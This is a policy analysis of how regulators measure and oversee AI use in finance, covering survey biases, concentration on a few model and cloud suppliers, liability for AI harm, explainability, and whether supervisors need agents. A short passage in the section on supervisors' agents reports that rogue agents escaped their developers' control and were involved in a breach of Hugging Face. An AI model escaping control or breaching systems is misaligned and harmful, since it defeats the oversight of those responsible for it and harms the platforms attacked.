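Authorities also learn from less formal contact. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) describes three meetings the Bank held in late 2025, one with British-focused banks, one with the largest global banks and one with insurers. Several participants said that their usual way of checking models, which relies on understanding how inputs lead to outputs, would not work for generative and agentic AI. Supervisors would probably not learn of this problem with firms' controls by asking a question such as "do you validate your models?"

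The Bank and the FCA also run a forum called the AI Consortium. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members explained how AI systems at different firms could fail together even if the firms use different models, because the systems act fast, have more autonomy and share some dependencies. Some members suggested "circuit breakers", preset limits that stop a system automatically.

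Such forums attract firms with an interest in AI, and firms may be less frank in front of their supervisor. Public showcases are even more selective. In November 2026 the FCA launched an online observatory of AI uses from more than 200 organisations. Because firms apply to appear in it, the observatory is a poor guide to how common or safe these uses are, though it is useful for learning what is possible.

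### The British survey

The Bank of England and the FCA published their fourth survey of AI in British finance on 26 October 2026. Participation was voluntary, and firms had until 31 July to respond, according to *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (Berchem, 2026). Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI.

Most of the detailed results come from the 105 firms that completed the full survey. Of these, 80% had deployed AI agents and another 14% planned to within a year. Only 2%, or about two firms, had given agents broad autonomy. Most agents recommended an action, and people decided on it and carried it out. Lewis Silkin reports that firms were willing to use agents for coding, internal productivity and messages to customers. Even including planned systems, fewer than 10% expected agents to make trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers.

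The 80% is 84 of 105 firms, though it is sometimes quoted as a share of all 196 respondents. That share could be as low as 43%, if none of the other 91 respondents had agents. It is at most 86%, since a firm without AI has no AI agents.

In the Cambridge survey, 52% of firms were at least piloting agents and 23% were beyond the pilot stage. The British figure is higher partly because it is six to nine months more recent, and perhaps because firms with a lot of AI were more willing to complete the full survey. It may also be higher because a firm counts as having deployed an agent even if its only agent helps its programmers.

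The survey found that AI was heavily concentrated in a few firms. The ten largest users, about 5% of respondents, accounted for 43% of all AI systems reported and 62% of those that firms considered highly material, meaning that a failure could do serious damage. Although 94% of respondents had firm-wide AI policies or standards, respondents were much less likely to keep monitoring a system after launch than to review it beforehand.

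These results describe only the firms that answered, and many more did not. Among firms that report wholesale market transactions alone, the FCA oversees around 9,000 small ones, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). The article's statement that "86% of firms now use AI" is broader than a survey of 196 volunteers can support.

The change over time is uncertain too. In the previous survey, in 2024, 75% of the 118 respondents used AI. The Bank of England found that adoption then ranged from 95% of insurers to 57% of the group that includes exchanges and payment firms. With differences that large, the overall figure can change simply because a different mix of firms responds.

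### The Maltese survey

Malta's financial authority, the MFSA, surveyed 214 licensed firms between June and August 2025, and 207 of them (96.7%) responded. The questionnaire was based on an initiative of the European Securities and Markets Authority. MFSA's *AI Adoption in Malta's Financial Services Sector* (2026) reports that only 39% of respondents were testing AI or using it in production, usually for a small number of tasks. Nearly 70% had invested nothing in AI in 2024, although parent groups abroad may have paid for some firms' AI.

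The seven missing answers can hardly have affected the result. The share would be 41% if all seven firms used AI and 38% if none did.

The MFSA also found that many firms let staff use public generative AI tools, but that fewer than half of these firms had a formal policy on how to use them, a weakness the regulator could act on. Around 60% of all respondents had an approved AI policy of some kind, and about 40% had plans in case their AI stopped working.

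### How the Cambridge figure compares

Malta's figure of 39% for firms testing or using AI is less than half the Cambridge centre's 81% for firms at least piloting it, although the two thresholds are very similar. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites a government survey of businesses in general, in which 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI in early 2025.

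| Survey | When | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England and FCA | 2026 | 196 volunteers | Using AI | 86% |
| Cambridge centre | October 2025 to January 2026 | 352 volunteers | At least piloting | 81% |
| Bank of England and FCA | 2024 | 118 respondents | Using AI | 75% |
| MFSA | June to August 2025 | 97% of 214 firms | Testing or in production | 39% |
| UK government | Early 2025 | Finance and real estate firms | Had adopted AI | 21% |

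Among the British surveys that seem to support the 81%, the 2026 one has the same weakness, since firms chose whether to answer. If AI users are more likely to answer both surveys, the results can agree and still both be too high. The low government figure also has problems, because it includes estate agents and other property businesses, and adoption across the economy was more than twice as high among larger firms as among smaller ones.

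Malta provides a better test. In the Cambridge sample, 287 firms were at least piloting AI and 65 were not, a ratio of 4.4 to 1. In Malta the ratio was about 0.64 to 1. If firms everywhere adopted AI at Malta's rate, those with AI must have been about seven times as likely as the others to answer the Cambridge survey (4.4 ÷ 0.64 = 6.9). That bias would be large but possible for a questionnaire about AI that circulated partly on LinkedIn.

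Some of the difference between the Maltese and Cambridge surveys is probably real, because Malta is a small financial centre and its survey closed a few months earlier. But it is hard to believe that all of it is. The 81% is best read as the share among firms interested enough to respond, and the share among all licensed firms is probably well below that.

At Malta's rate, firms would be behind the authorities in the Cambridge survey, 52% of which were at least piloting AI. The authorities also volunteered to take part, so their figure may be too high as well. Still, the comparison shows how much the headline gap depends on which firms answer.

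### National frameworks and guidance

More authorities had a national AI framework to refer to than had data on how firms were using AI. In the Cambridge survey, 61 of 126 authorities (48%) said a framework applied to their financial sector, 20 said one was in development, 39 had none, and six were unsure. The share with a framework in place was 55% in advanced economies and 44% in emerging ones. It was highest in the Middle East and North Africa (62%) and Europe (59%), and lowest in Latin America and the Caribbean (32%).

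The 48% of authorities that reported a "framework" may not all have had rules on how a bank can use AI. The centre also describes these answers as a "national AI strategy and guidelines", and most authorities relied on guidelines for the whole economy rather than ones for finance.

The EU's AI Act was the most common outside reference, used by 52 of 125 authorities. The survey included only 35 authorities in Europe, so at least 17 authorities elsewhere used it. Almost as many authorities (51) referred to guidance from international financial bodies.

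Firms seem unsure which rules apply to them. Of 333 firms, 216 said that both AI-specific and financial regulation covered their use of AI, while 193 said they were not currently subject to any requirements on it. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and at least 76 firms must have chosen both of these. Those firms misunderstood either the rules or the question.

Clarifying and updating AI guidance was a priority for 98 of 124 authorities (79%), 69% of firms and 67% of AI vendors. Among authorities, it tied for first place with investing in supervisory tools and skills. Authorities write much of this guidance themselves, so many of them were in effect calling for improvements to their own work.

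British firms gave a different answer at the Bank of England's roundtables, where most participants saw no need yet for detailed guidance or rules specific to AI and praised the Bank's existing principles on model risk. They had reason to be polite to their supervisor, and perhaps to discourage new rules. But the two results are compatible if firms want help with existing rules. Several participants asked the Bank to share examples of good and bad practice it had seen, and Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) also describes firms that wanted practical guidance but did not think current rules blocked safe adoption.

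### The "wait-and-see" dispute in Britain

The Treasury Committee, a cross-party group of British MPs, concluded that the authorities were not doing enough to stop AI from harming consumers or destabilising markets. Its report, *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, accused them of a "wait-and-see" approach. The report was published on 20 January 2026 after an inquiry of almost a year.

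The MPs wanted the Bank of England and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests so that firms could prepare for market shocks set off by automated systems, according to Reuters' *Britain needs ‘AI stress tests’ for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026). They also wanted the FCA to explain in detail, before the end of 2026, how its consumer protection rules apply to firms' use of AI, and they wanted the Treasury to bring major AI and cloud suppliers under direct oversight.

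The committee published the replies on 16 April. Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026) reports that the Treasury, the Bank and the FCA rejected that description and argued that existing rules already covered AI. The Bank listed its principles on model risk, its contacts with industry and its plan to raise AI in supervisory meetings during 2026. Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) adds that the FCA pointed to a 2024 document explaining how its rules apply and to its "Supercharged Sandbox", where firms can experiment with AI using real-world data.

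The Bank had also begun to study how AI agents might affect markets. Bruce (2026), in *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, describes simulations of "herding". If several firms' agents react to a fall in prices by selling, their sales push prices down further, which can trigger more selling. Simulations let the Bank look for the conditions that start this spiral before it happens. They also partly make up for the missing data on market correlations, although their reliability depends on their assumptions about how real agents behave.

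This is close to what the MPs had asked for, but it isn't a stress test that individual firms must take. Meg Hillier, who chairs the committee, said the Bank was "grasping the nettle to some extent" and aimed most of her remaining criticism at the Treasury.

Few authorities in the world had done more than the Bank and the FCA to gather information, so it was unfair to call that work "wait and see". The phrase fit their rule-making better, because they had decided to rely on existing rules and see whether problems appeared. They openly defended that choice.

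In January 2026, the same month as the committee's report, the FCA began a review of how AI could change retail financial services. Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, led the work, which the FCA published in July as *The Mills Review*. In the foreword, Mills wrote that nobody should "rush to write rules" but that the groundwork for safe adoption had to speed up. PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026) reports that Mills went further in an interview with the Financial Times, saying that the FCA would need greater authority to keep up. The headline presents Mills's view as the FCA's, but in October the FCA's chief executive told MPs that it was not asking for new powers yet.

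The FCA is acting on six of the review's seven recommendations. On 19 October it also published examples of good and poor practice, collected by testing AI with firms during the year. One firm kept a live list of signs that a customer might be vulnerable, so that its chatbot could alert a human adviser when they appeared. Others had exaggerated what their AI could do, or had added controls only after launch. The Paypers reports that the FCA plans to update the material as technology changes. The examples partly provide the guidance that MPs wanted by the end of the year, but firms can't rely on them as they could on a clear statement of what a rule requires.

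### Whether ordinary supervision is enough

The Cambridge centre argues that authorities cannot oversee AI successfully "without hard data". This claim is too strong if it means that every authority needs a dedicated survey.

Supervisors can learn a great deal about AI through ordinary supervision, because the most important AI is concentrated in a few large firms that they already meet often. An authority that thoroughly understood the ten biggest AI users in the British survey would know about most of the highly material systems reported in it. In a country with only five banks, supervisors can ask each bank about its AI.

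Events in Britain in 2026 support this view. On 1 April, months before the new survey opened, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, judged that firms had not yet deployed agentic AI in ways that posed a systemic risk. The survey later found that firms used many agents but that very few had broad autonomy. The committee seems to have judged the situation about right from other sources, even though its latest survey data were from 2024. It also warned that the risk could grow quickly, and supervisors are more likely to notice that in time through meetings with firms than through a survey every two years.

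But meetings and inspections are a poor way to find problems spread thinly across many firms. A supervisor is unlikely to visit a small fund manager to ask whether it has a chatbot policy, and the MFSA discovered how common that gap was only by asking everyone. Notes from separate meetings are also hard to combine. One team may record that a bank "uses AI in trading" while another names the model and its supplier, so nobody can tell how many banks depend on the same model or supplier.

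Both methods miss AI that people use outside the firms an authority oversees, so the authority has to survey the public to learn about it. The Paypers reports that 80% of less-experienced investors between 18 and 40 have used AI to help with their investments. It also reports that only 40% of consumers know they have no recourse if they act on a general-purpose chatbot's advice and it turns out badly.

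To learn about AI across the whole sector, an authority therefore has to ask many firms the same questions, but it may not need a separate survey. It could add a few well-defined questions to the returns that firms already file, which would reach all of them, including those that never volunteer. This takes staff time to design and check, which is a real burden for a small authority, but it doesn't require the authority to use AI. Malta's example suggests that small authorities can manage it, especially if they start from a questionnaire already written by an international body.

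## Shared AI suppliers and who answers for failures

An authority would learn only what firms know about their own AI, even from complete returns. Many firms buy that AI from the same few companies, so a fault at one supplier can cause trouble at dozens of banks and insurers at once, including well-run ones.

### How one supplier's problem reaches many firms

The simplest case is an outage. A bank's chatbot typically sends each customer's question over the internet to a supplier's model. If the supplier's computers fail, every bank chatbot that relies on that model stops working. A well-prepared bank could switch to a second supplier, but if 50 banks switch at once, that supplier may not have enough computing power for them all. According to the Bank of England's minutes, members of its AI Consortium discussed how the concentration of computing capacity and expertise could limit firms' ability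 to respond to this kind of disruption.

A price rise also affects every customer, though it does not interrupt service. A firm that has written instructions, run tests and trained staff for one model would have to repeat much of that work to switch to another, so it may decide to pay the higher price.

A faulty update is harder to notice than an outage because the service keeps running. Suppose ten lenders use the same model to read applicants' bank statements, and a new version starts treating irregular income as a sign of financial trouble. All ten begin refusing more self-employed people on the same day. Each lender sees a small rise in refusals, which could easily be due to a change in who is applying. A person refused by one lender is also refused by the next. Members of the AI Consortium said that suppliers often change their models at short notice and that firms have limited control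 over these changes.

No single firm can see how much the industry relies on the same suppliers, because it knows its own contracts but not its competitors'. It may not know who supplies its suppliers either. A bank could buy a chatbot, a fraud detector and a document reader from three vendors and believe it has spread its risk, even though all three products run on one company's model. In a commentary on the Cambridge survey, staff of the Bank for International Settlements divide the AI supply chain into five layers: hardware, cloud services, training data, foundation models and applications. Firms with different applications may share a model, and even those with different models may share a cloud provider. Combined supplier registers would reveal these links, but only 18% of authorities in the survey collected data on firms' dependence on AI suppliers.

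### How many firms use the same suppliers

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance asked respondents whose foundation models they used. These were the six most common answers:

| Supplier | Firms (of 342) | All respondents (of 615) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 261 (76%) | 423 (69%) |
| Google | 194 (57%) | 288 (47%) |
| Anthropic | 118 (35%) | 197 (32%) |
| Microsoft | 63 (18%) | 133 (22%) |
| Meta | 68 (20%) | 121 (20%) |
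| DeepSeek | 52 (15%) | 98 (16%) |

These are shares of users, so a bank where a few people draft emails with ChatGPT counts as much as a lender that runs every application through an OpenAI model. The centre didn't publish how much firms spent with each supplier or how important the work was. The 76% therefore doesn't measure OpenAI's share of the industry's AI work, or the share of firms that an outage there would stop from operating.

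Many firms also use several suppliers. The 325 firms with at least one foundation model selected the 12 suppliers in the centre's breakdown 943 times, an average of 2.9 per firm. OpenAI accounted for 28% of those selections, and the top three suppliers for 61%. Having several suppliers protects a firm only if one can take over from another. A bank that uses OpenAI for customer service and Anthropic for programming may have no replacement ready for either.

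In the centre's counts, the top five providers of foundation models received 68% of all mentions, or 77% if the "others" category is left out. These counts don't support the claim by Bank for International Settlements staff that five providers account for over 80% of the foundation models respondents used.

Downloaded models, such as those from Meta and DeepSeek, create less risk of an outage because they would keep working if the developer went offline. A flaw in a popular one could still affect every firm that uses it.

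Cloud services add to the dependence. Of the 82 firms on Google's cloud, 72 (88%) also used Google's models, compared with 35% for Microsoft and 23% for Amazon. Part of the 88% reflects the popularity of Google's models, since roughly 47% of firms that weren't on its cloud used them too. But firms on its cloud were still much more likely to use them, and a firm that gets both services from Google could lose access to its stored data and its AI in the same outage. The Microsoft figure understates this dependence because it counts only Microsoft's own models, and Microsoft's cloud also sells access to OpenAI's.

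### Suppliers in the British survey

The 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA comes closer to measuring dependence because it counted AI systems and asked firms how material each one was. Lewis Silkin reports that third parties supplied 39% of all systems and 53% of the highly material ones. The overall share was a third in the Bank of England's 2024 survey, up from 17% in 2022.

The 53% reflects large firms more than typical ones, since ten respondents accounted for most of the highly material systems. The 39% may understate dependence on suppliers. In the Cambridge survey, 63% of firms had internal workflows built on outside foundation models. A British bank could reasonably report such a workflow as its own system, even though the workflow would stop working if the supplier failed.

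Three companies accounted for 54% of firms' relationships with model providers, up from 44% in 2024. For cloud services, the top three companies' share rose from 73% to 79%. Either increase may partly reflect a different mix of firms in each survey. The 54% is a count of relationships, so a small trial counts as much as a contract for a bank's main fraud system. The similar figure in the Cambridge survey, 61% for the top three, is a count of mentions. Neither figure measures share of spending.

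Firms described many of their cloud relationships as highly critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested their exit plans for moving to another supplier. A firm that hasn't tested its plan can't be sure that it could move its data in time or that the replacement would do the same job.

They also knew much less about the AI they bought. For systems built in-house, 77% relied on deep technical understanding, compared with 24% for third-party systems. Most relied on the vendor's assurances and contractual protections for third-party systems.

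### Who should answer for harm

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance asked who should bear primary accountability for harm caused by AI. The main answers were:

| Answer | Firms | AI vendors | Authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regulated firm | 18% | 16% | 38% |
| Shared or joint liability | 22% | 24% | 9% |
| Case by case | 35% | 39% | 29% |
| The vendor directly | 8% | 5% | 3% |

Authorities were about twice as likely as firms to say that the regulated firm should be responsible for AI failures. But few firms wanted vendors to be solely responsible, and the most common answer among both firms and vendors was to decide case by case.

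Under shared liability, each party pays only for its own share of the harm, while under joint liability the injured person can recover the full amount from any of the parties. When liability is decided case by case, the firm and its vendor typically settle it in their contract.

Suppose a vendor updates its credit model, and a lender using it wrongly refuses loans to 200 small businesses. A court decides that each business lost £5,000, or £1 million in total. It puts 70% of the blame on the vendor for the faulty update and 30% on the lender for failing to test it. The businesses' position then depends on the type of liability:

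| Type of liability | Claim against the lender | Claim against the vendor | Unpaid if the vendor is bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated firm responsible | £1 million | None | Nothing |
| Shared | £300,000 | £700,000 | £700,000 |
| Joint | Up to £1 million | Up to £1 million | Nothing |
| Case by case | Depends on the case | Depends on the case | Up to £1 million |

With joint liability, the businesses still receive only £1 million in total, and whichever company pays can normally try to recover the other's share. With case-by-case liability, the vendor might owe everything if it changed the model without warning, while the lender might owe everything if it ignored a month's notice of the change.

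The centre's main chart combines shared and joint liability, although the example shows that they treat customers differently. In a more detailed chart that separates them, 15% of firms and 5% of authorities chose shared liability, while 8% of firms and 5% of authorities chose joint liability. Much of the extra support among firms is therefore for shared liability, which could leave customers seeking compensation from a software company they have never dealt with.

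Authorities have a good case for holding the regulated firm responsible. The firm chose the model, has a contract with the customer, and is under the authority's power. In a commentary published by the centre, Eric Duflos of CGAP warned that liability becomes diluted when developers, providers, deployers and users all contribute to the harm. He called for rules that establish who is responsible.

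Firms can reply that they can't prevent a fault in a model whose workings they aren't allowed to see. This is a fair complaint about who should bear the final cost, but a weak reason to make customers wait, because a lender can compensate them first and then claim from the vendor. In the example, if the vendor contract capped that claim at £200,000, the lender would pay the remaining £800,000. Large banks can probably negotiate better terms than small ones, so the rule that authorities favour is harder on small firms.

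The survey question doesn't separate these two stages. "Accountability" could mean answering to the authority, compensating the customer or bearing the final cost, and respondents may have disagreed partly because they read it differently. British authorities are clear about who must answer to them. The FCA expects senior managers to be personally responsible for AI systems, according to The Legal 500's report of a speech in October 2026.

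### What authorities can require of suppliers

Financial authorities have traditionally dealt with technology suppliers through the firms that use them. The European Union and the UK now also let authorities oversee the most important suppliers directly.

In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to keep registers of their contracts for technology services. The three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets collected these registers and used them to help decide which suppliers were critical, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* reports that a supplier then has six weeks to object. Suppliers that serve only their own corporate group or a single country are exempt.

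The authorities published the first list, of 19 companies, on 18 November 2025. It includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, along with data centre operators, telecoms companies and specialist financial technology firms, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*. Authorities can inspect these companies on site, require extensive reporting and analyse their risks every year. The EU authorities have only about 30 supervisors for this work, who work in teams with national officials, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*.

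In the UK, the Treasury decides which suppliers are critical, usually on the recommendation of financial regulators. It can designate a supplier only if a failure of its services to financial firms could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA can then set and enforce rules for the supplier, demand information and investigate (HM Treasury, 2024).

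The regime came into force on 1 January 2025, but the first designations took effect only on 13 July 2026. They cover Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026) describes them as part of a rolling programme, with more expected.

Neither of these lists includes a company that specialises in AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Both include some AI suppliers, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell AI models, but these three were obvious candidates because of their cloud services. It is less clear how far the oversight extends to their models. In the UK, it covers only the systemic services that a company provides to the financial sector, according to HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026). Storing a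 bank's records could easily qualify, while supplying an AI model that helps its staff write reports probably wouldn't.

OpenAI can be absent despite being the most widely used model supplier in the Cambridge survey, because the UK test concerns the damage a supplier's failure would do, which the survey doesn't measure. If most firms use OpenAI's models for drafting and programming, an outage would be expensive and annoying but wouldn't threaten the financial system. This argument gets weaker as firms buy more of their most material AI from outside suppliers. In its *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, the Bank of England told MPs that its AI Consortium was working on concentration risks, including those from model providers.

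Direct oversight can make suppliers' failures rarer and shorter, but it doesn't reduce the number of firms that depend on each supplier. Price rises are mainly a matter for competition authorities. Both regimes leave financial firms responsible for managing the risks from their suppliers, so a bank can't defend itself by saying that an authority oversees its cloud provider.

### Explaining what a model did

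A firm that answers for a model's decisions must be able to give reasons for them. A borrower who is refused a loan, for example, needs an explanation of the result. The centre uses "explainability" for how well people, including those without technical training, understand a model's results, and "interpretability" for how well people understand its inner workings. In the Cambridge survey, 98 of 125 authorities (79%) called explainability and interpretability critical or important to their objectives.

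Most explainability methods use a simple model to approximate a complicated one. To explain why a lender's model rejected an application, software can create hundreds of slightly altered copies of it, some with a higher income and others with less debt. The software then runs the copies through the model, fits a simple formula to the results and reports which factors mattered most. A method called LIME works roughly this way. Because the explanation describes the approximation, it can sound convincing and still be wrong about the real model.

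The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance puts the share of firms using explainability methods at 50% in its chapter on risks but at "fewer than a quarter" in its conclusion. The 50% comes from a direct question. Of 340 firms, 170 said they used such methods, 93 said they didn't, and 77 said they were unsure or that the question didn't apply. The centre gives no source for the lower figure, but it probably comes from a list of AI technologies on which 79 of 352 firms (22%) selected "explainable AI". CGAP's commentary gives 23%, which fits the same 79 firms if about ten that skipped the question are left out.

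The two questions could easily produce different answers, because a bank that uses LIME to check its credit model might count it as part of its machine learning and not tick "explainable AI" as a separate technology. The 50% is therefore the better estimate of how many firms use any such method, though some may have said yes because it sounds responsible. It doesn't show whether a firm applies the method to all its important models or just one.

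The difference between the 79% of authorities and the 50% of firms has no clear meaning because the two percentages measure different things, though the centre calls it a gap between expectations and practice. A firm that uses AI only to write software, for example, has little need to explain individual decisions. The centre also asked both groups a question that allows a better comparison, and 56% of authorities but only 37% of firms named opaque models as a leading risk. Firms also seem to lack skills, since 68 of 131 vendors (52%) rated their clients' expertise with explainability tools as low or non-existent.

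For the largest models, firms may have to rely more on testing what a system does. Several participants at the Bank of England's roundtables wanted risk management to put more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. A lender could, for example, submit pairs of applications that are identical except for the applicant's postcode and see whether the answers differ. The lender can test a vendor's model this way without seeing inside it, but has to repeat the tests after every update, so it needs the vendor to announce updates in advance.

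Supervisors may be able to run similar checks themselves. Project Noor, led by the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements with the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and the FCA, is developing a prototype for checking how transparent, fair and robust a firm's models are. Participants in its workshops said some firms and authorities already had mature explainability practices but no standard way of assessing them.

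Lenders need both to test their models' outcomes and to explain individual decisions. Tests can show that a model treats similar applicants differently, which a plausible explanation of a single decision might hide, but they can't identify which fact counted against a particular refused applicant. If a complex model's decisions can't be reliably explained, a simpler model may be better even if it predicts defaults slightly less well.

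## Whether supervisors need AI agents of their own

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance wants authorities to ask firms for better tests and explanations. In a passage headed "call for action", its researchers write that authorities must also "adopt agentic AI capabilities themselves to match the systems they oversee". About 28% of authorities in the survey were at least piloting agents, compared with 52% of firms, so most authorities would be new to using them.

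### The centre's argument

The argument has three steps:

1. Firms are letting AI do more on its own, and it acts faster than people can.
2. People can therefore no longer review everything it does.
3. So authorities need agents that can monitor firms' AI, test it, simulate what might go wrong and respond, all at machine speed.

The centre supports the first two steps with figures on software development, the most mature use of AI among firms. 42% of firms had fully deployed AI for this work, and another 33% were developing it. The centre's researchers argue that AI now writes so much code, so quickly, that manual review is close to impossible. But the figures don't show how much of that code goes live without anyone reading it. Firms can also run automated tests on AI-written code. Since supervisors don't normally read banks' code line by line, most of the extra reviewing falls on the banks.

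The centre also asked AI vendors about the most autonomous product they offer:

| Highest level of autonomy | Finance specialists | Other vendors |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommends, a person decides | 11 (18%) | 19 (23%) |
| AI acts once a person approves | 13 (22%) | 28 (34%) |
| AI acts, but a person can intervene | 19 (32%) | 18 (22%) |
| AI acts with no human involvement | 17 (28%) | 18 (22%) |
| Total | 60 | 83 |

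In the third and fourth rows combined, 36 of the 60 finance specialists (60%) sell something that can act without prior approval, compared with 36 of the 83 other vendors (43%). That difference is barely larger than chance alone could explain. The centre calls the other vendors "general-purpose", although most of them also sell products tailored to finance.

The 60% is a share of vendors, based on what their most autonomous product can do rather than how banks use it. A bank can buy a tool that can block payments by itself and set it to require approval first. The centre's examples of highly autonomous work, such as monitoring transactions and sorting alerts, are also narrow. In the British survey, only about 2% of firms had given agents broad autonomy.

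Still, other evidence supports the first two steps. Participants at the Bank of England's roundtables said that agentic AI was challenging the idea of a "human in the loop", a person who approves each action. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that JPMorgan planned to deploy agents in 2026 that could run for hours on their own. However, the bank's chief analytics officer said that longer-running agents were not yet secure enough for corporate use. Agents have already escaped their developers' control. *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, a Reuters report published by Khaleej Times in October 2026, says that rogue agents developed by OpenAI were involved in a breach of Hugging Face, an AI platform.

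### Danielsson and Uthemann on faster crises

The economists Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada reach a similar conclusion by studying how financial crises develop. In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (2024), they use game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They find that AI makes crises faster and more severe by amplifying existing weaknesses in the financial system: heavy borrowing, shortages of ready cash and a lack of information about who is exposed to what.

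Part of the reason is what economists call strategic complementarity, where one firm's action gives others more reason to do the same. Suppose two banks each hold bonds worth £100 million, and a rumour makes both of them nervous. The table shows what one bank ends up with, depending on what the other does:

| | Other bank holds | Other bank sells |
|---|---|---|
| This bank holds | £100 million | £80 million |
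| This bank sells | £95 million | £88 million |

Each bank does better by matching what it expects the other to do, whether that is holding (£100 million against £95 million) or selling (£88 million against £80 million). Either expectation can be self-fulfilling, and if both banks sell, each ends up £12 million worse off than if both had held. People might take days to decide, which leaves time for phone calls and reassurance. AI systems that read the same data and draw the same conclusion could both sell within minutes.

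A central bank could stop the rush by promising to buy the bonds for £96 million, because a bank that waited would then get at least that much and gain nothing by selling first. But the central bank has to make the promise before the damage is done. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore propose that authorities develop their own AI systems, connect them directly to firms' AI and set up crisis facilities that start automatically. An authority could use the connection to test how each bank's system would respond to a 10% fall in prices, then combine the results to see whether they would all sell at once, which no bank could find out alone.

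The Systemic Risk Centre (2025), a research group at the London School of Economics, expects authorities to fall further behind the private sector in using AI because they are short of money and experts. World Commerce Review's *How authorities should tackle AI challenges* argues that authorities can't outpace the private sector but can narrow the gap if supervisors and financial stability staff lead the work instead of leaving it to IT or innovation teams. This advice is sensible because supervisors at some authorities rarely used AI tools that were separate from their normal procedures.

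This case is stronger than the Cambridge centre's because it involves a job that depends on speed and that firms can't do for themselves. However, it comes from a model of how crises could unfold, and the emergency response in that model doesn't have to involve an AI agent. Stock exchanges already halt trading automatically when prices fall by a preset amount, and a central bank could design a lending facility that opens under a similarly simple rule.

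An agent might give earlier warning of a crisis, but Danielsson and Uthemann's own work gives reasons for doubt. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) points out that there are few past crises to learn from, a problem that may also hold back AI in stress tests. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) add that the data needed to spot growing weaknesses isn't available until it is too late. Better software would not have solved this problem before the 2008 crisis, because nobody had collected the necessary data and the law prevented authorities from combining much of what did exist.

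### Whether the conclusion follows

The Cambridge survey can't show that authorities with more AI supervise better, because authorities reported how far they had adopted AI but not how many problems they had caught, how quickly they had acted or how often they had been wrong. Even if authorities with more AI do supervise better, AI might not be the cause, since a rich authority can afford both AI and experienced staff.

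An authority could test the claim on old cases whose outcomes it knows. It could divide the files at random between supervisors with an agent and supervisors without one, then count the serious problems that each group found and missed. It would also need to count false alarms, because an agent could catch every problem by flagging every bank.

Supervisors don't necessarily need AI agents of their own just because firms' AI acts quickly. For many years, computers have traded shares faster than people can react, and authorities have responded largely by requiring exchanges and trading firms to have automatic limits and halts. They could require similar controls on firms' AI agents. For example, a bank could let an agent make payments of up to £10,000, require a person to approve anything larger, record every step and keep a switch that stops the agent at once. These controls work at machine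 speed because they are part of the bank's own systems.

Khaleej Times reports, citing unnamed sources, that the three main US federal banking regulators have already asked banks what limits they place on agents, whether they can audit an agent's decisions and how they would shut one down. On 4 November 2026 one of the three, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued a framework for examiners who assess generative and agentic AI. According to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, it covers restrictions on what a system can access, human approval for consequential decisions, and records detailed enough to reconstruct the system's significant actions. Under the framework, banks should also be able to suspend a system and reverse harmful actions.

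An examiner can ask about all of this without using an agent. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* explains that examiners are to treat AI as something that can add to or change the risks banks already manage, such as operational and credit risk. But the framework creates no new requirements for banks, so its effect will depend on how firmly examiners use the powers they already have.

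The Financial Stability Board also expects people to struggle to keep up with AI, but in a 2026 consultation it suggested that banks, rather than authorities, use AI to monitor AI, The Asian Banker reports. One could therefore accept the first two steps of the Cambridge argument and still conclude that firms should do the extra monitoring themselves.

A supervisor's own AI would be most useful for checking firms' claims independently and for looking across many firms at once. A bank may believe that its controls work when they don't, and a supervisor who wants to check could face millions of log entries. Ordinary software can search them for known breaches, such as a payment above the limit, but AI may be better at finding a pattern that nobody thought to look for. Controls at individual banks also can't prevent 20 well-run banks from selling the same bonds at the same moment.

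Workload is another reason to automate. PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* reports that the FCA is building AI into its supervision and enforcement as it prepares to oversee about 60,000 more businesses for money laundering, on top of the roughly 35,500 firms whose conduct it already regulates. The agency can't inspect them all regularly, and would need help choosing which to visit even if none of them used AI.

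### Dividing the work between agents and people

World Bank staff are more cautious in the summary the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance published with its results. They report a consensus among the authorities they dealt with in emerging economies that AI should "augment, not replace, independent supervisory judgement". On this view, supervisors must have the final say over any decision AI helps them make and be able to explain it.

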